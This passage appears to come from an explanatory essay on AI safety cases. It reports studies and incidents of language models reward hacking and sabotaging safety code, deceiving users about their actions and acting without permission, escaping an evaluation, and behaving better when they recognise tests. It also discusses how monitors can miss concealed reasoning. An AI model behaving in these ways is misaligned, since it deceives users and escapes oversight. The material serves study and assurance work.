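In the flattery case, the ratings favoured the behaviour that appeared, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour in situations that have little to do with the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without saying so. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

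In a control experiment, the assistant in the training data gave the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the original model's misalignment. The original model may have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw from a user who hadn't asked for one.

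The 20% rate applies only to the eight questions the researchers selected, and the rate was lower on a wider set. The effect doesn't depend on training with code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of these models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A version of the original study that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some more capable models.

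Reviewers might notice insecure code in a dataset, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes data in which they would find nothing wrong. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, the student also gave some misaligned answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

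The effect generally required teacher and student to come from the same base model, and a little mathematics helps to explain why. Suppose that the teacher's adjustable values differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. For any input, its output then differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each value. If the student starts as the base model and takes a small training step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its component in the direction of Δ is proportional to

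ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's values, whatever the input is about. This covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict which traits a full training run will pass on. But it does suggest that reading the data can't rule out a transfer, and that developers need to record which model produced them. (With planted documents, by contrast, a reviewer who found one could at least see what was wrong with it.)

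The same examples can also teach a model different things, depending on the instructions that accompany them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they included an instruction to speak Spanish in every training example, then tested the model without it, the model mostly answered in English but still in capitals. The instruction already made Spanish responses more likely, so training did less to make the model use Spanish in general.

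*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that was given information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, which is known as *reward hacking*, and also became misaligned outside those tasks. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

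That is useful if developers can't find every fault in their graders. The faults can still do harm, because the model has learned to cheat, and a user's instruction that resembles the one from training might bring the unwanted behaviour back. The result also complicates assurance, because a reviewer can't work out t(x), the output the data teach, from the responses alone, and has to consider the instructions given with them and the model that wrote them.

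### Conflicts inside the rules

Even perfect training wouldn't settle a case that the document leaves open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a response has to favour one value over another, such as fairness to customers over a company's profit. They gave these to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found significant disagreement between the models' responses in more than 70,000 scenarios.

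Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things, so the researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. The five models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the document's rules in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. In many of these scenarios, the rules conflicted or were too vague to decide between the responses.

Three language models judged whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and they disagreed too. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If developers used such judges as graders, the choice of judge would affect what the model learned. In the terms used for the detector, the required output r(x) is undefined for some of these prompts, so better training can't bring a model closer to it.

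The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the study can't show how often users meet such conflicts. It does provide a list of places where a document could be clarified. OpenAI acknowledges that clarification has limits, since one default behaviour can't suit every user in every culture.

### What a system card offers

When developers release an important model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and the results of safety tests. A card may include how often the model refuses dangerous requests or what outside testers managed to make it do. This gives outsiders far more to examine than an assurance that the model is safe. But it is mainly a list of results, and readers often have to work out which claim each result supports and what would undermine that claim.

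In 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI explained after the flattery case that tests of deception and invented facts served mainly to track progress. A system card could therefore have reported excellent results on the first group of tests while results on the second did not affect the decision to release.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and *adversarial auditing*, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests can measure failure rates, but only in the situations they include. An audit can uncover a failure but doesn't show how often it occurs in use, because auditors search for failures deliberately. Monitoring draws on real tasks, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

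OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees used a new model for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. In September 2026, it also published six reports on misbehaving models. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes some that hid mistakes from users and others that uploaded files to the internet to create citations. OpenAI warned against using the six cases to judge how often its models misbehave. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the models performed and how many failures went unnoticed.

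### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was deceptive about its own actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

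The model had meanwhile become better at finishing its tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that staying within bounds is hard to balance against pushing through obstacles. A simple score can hide this conflict. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 need a permission that the agent doesn't have. An agent that stops to ask finishes 90, and one that goes ahead finishes all 100. If the score counts only finished tasks, the second agent scores higher even though it broke the rule 10 times. OpenAI hadn't established that its training had this flaw in scoring, and planned to investigate what caused the regression.

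The decision was easier than the one about GPT-4o because the measurements had got worse, whereas GPT-4o had measured well and only a few testers were vaguely uneasy about it. Still, the decision is evidence that tests of honesty and authorisation can now stop a release. Jain's quoted remarks include no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell below the required standard, or how close GPT-6 Astra had been to it.

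### Safety cases for training

Researchers had already sketched safety cases for advanced language models. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, observed that developers could rule out some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, by showing that their models lacked the necessary abilities. More capable models would need a different argument. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) outlined a safety case covering *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend, but said that the outline lacked crucial details.

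OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. This is earlier than in AMLAS, where developers verify a finished model before deploying it. A stop-sign detector can't hurt anyone while it learns from photographs, but an AI agent that learns by using computers can do damage during training or testing, so the argument for its safety has to hold before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

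The technical guidelines cover three areas. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes these measures, among others:

- *Alignment:* developers review the training data with AI agents and by hand, adjust graders so that they penalise cheating, and set limits on how far a model may recognise tests before the run has to stop.
- *Containment:* they isolate the model from outside systems and have versions of the model try to break out, so that they can close the gaps.
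- *Monitoring:* a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run. Developers keep records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

Other guidelines, on decision-making, require people to record their dissent and imagine in advance how the run might fail, which resembles the search for defeaters. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must give their approval, and developers must investigate the causes of incidents and disclose what they find.

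These practices are sensible parts of a safety case, but a list of practices isn't yet an argument. A developer who reviewed every dataset would still have to explain why the remaining faults are tolerable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also don't cover how the model is used after training.

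The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes the proposal but doubts that all of it together would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He suggests counting an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it, which seems right. If containment stops 99 of 100 escape attempts, a record of only the successful ones would contain 1 incident, and the company would learn far too little about the model.

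By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The company relies most on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment once people use the model for practical work. It also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access. This follows the engineering advice to place little trust in the learned component, but that advice gets harder to follow as the product becomes more useful, because an agent needs access to outside systems to book a flight or repair a company's website.

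### When a model recognises the test

All test evidence relies on a component behaving the same way in a test as in use. A stop-sign detector cannot tell the two apart unless the images differ. A language model, however, may have been trained on text about safety tests and can recognize an artificial scenario. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. More capable models may well do better.

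There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two models to follow written rules against covert action. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But after training, the models' written reasoning also referred more often to being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning itself made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

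The effect on the zero-failure bound can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 task in 100 in use, recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Its failure rate in tests is only

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, but it recognises 90% of tests and always follows the rule in those. Its chance of passing 300 tests in a row is then 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, rather than the 5% the engineers expected. If they knew that the model recognised 90% of tests, they could run ten times as many, but if it recognised every test, no number would be enough. The share of tests a model recognises is hard to measure, because it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

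Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an attempt to examine how a model behaves when it is less able to recognise tests. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's responses mentioned that it might be being tested. Researchers then suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The change in behaviour gives some idea of how much the ordinary results depended on recognition, but only if the researchers had found the right patterns and disturbed little else.

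Developers can also reply that they don't depend on tests alone. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo is to examine four claims about *subversion*, which means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke it do not produce it.
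- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evaluation awareness directly weakens the second claim. The first claim rests on training records, which don't change when a model recognises a test, and the third rests on real work. Having these other kinds of evidence is better than running another 10,000 tests of the same kind. But the first claim doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave, since the experiments with insecure code and number sequences produced behaviour that no training example had demonstrated.

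The third claim also depends on the fourth. If monitors catch a share m of all attempts and report none in n independent tasks, the developer can exclude only attempt rates above about

3 / (m × n).

With a million tasks and monitors that catch half of all attempts, that is 6 per million. If the monitors catch 1%, it is 300 per million. Developers can estimate the catch rate, m, by planting known violations, but real attempts at concealment may be harder to catch than planted ones. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. This is one reason for its guideline that graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders punished bad reasoning, the model could learn to keep cheating without writing it down.

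The reply is therefore sound but limited. Different kinds of evidence can compensate for one another when their faults are independent, and developers have to argue for that independence, as engineers do with two detectors. Giving outsiders access makes the argument easier to check. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi argues that this arrangement gives less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

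### An operating domain without edges

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases for frontier AI as also referring to a given context. For SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the context was a country road in daylight with at most one pedestrian. A general chatbot has no comparable limits. People ask it about homework, contracts and symptoms, and the mix of requests changes over time. By 2025, OpenAI had found that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in that use than in a request for a recipe, so a domain assumption had become less accurate even though neither the rule nor the specified context had changed.

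Several engineering practices apply to language models with little change. Developers can choose people who have read the written rules to judge the test responses, instead of the raters who shaped the reward. They can treat every update as a new component, which would have been wise with GPT-4o. They can also test medical advice separately from programming and write down what would defeat each claim.

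The statistics carry over less well to language models. The overall failure rate from a stratified test depends on a list of situations and their shares of use. Usage records can supply shares for past use, but the list is never complete, and a new ability can create uses that no record contains. Testing single responses can also make an agent look much more reliable than it is on long tasks. If an agent oversteps its authority at 1 step in 10,000, and the steps are independent, it does so at least once in about 18% of tasks with 2,000 steps.

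Refinement fails here for a different reason than it did for the detector, whose developers couldn't define "stop sign" in terms of pixels. People who write a behaviour document can state their rules in the language the model uses, but they haven't decided how to resolve every conflict between the rules, and some conflicts will be discovered only when a user runs into them.

A narrower product is easier to specify and test. A company that uses a language model only to reschedule hospital appointments can list the permitted actions, have a conventional program block all others, and test the model on a sample of real requests. It can then specify fairly precisely what the model must do when a patient asks for an earlier date, but it still has to decide what should happen if the patient mentions chest pain.
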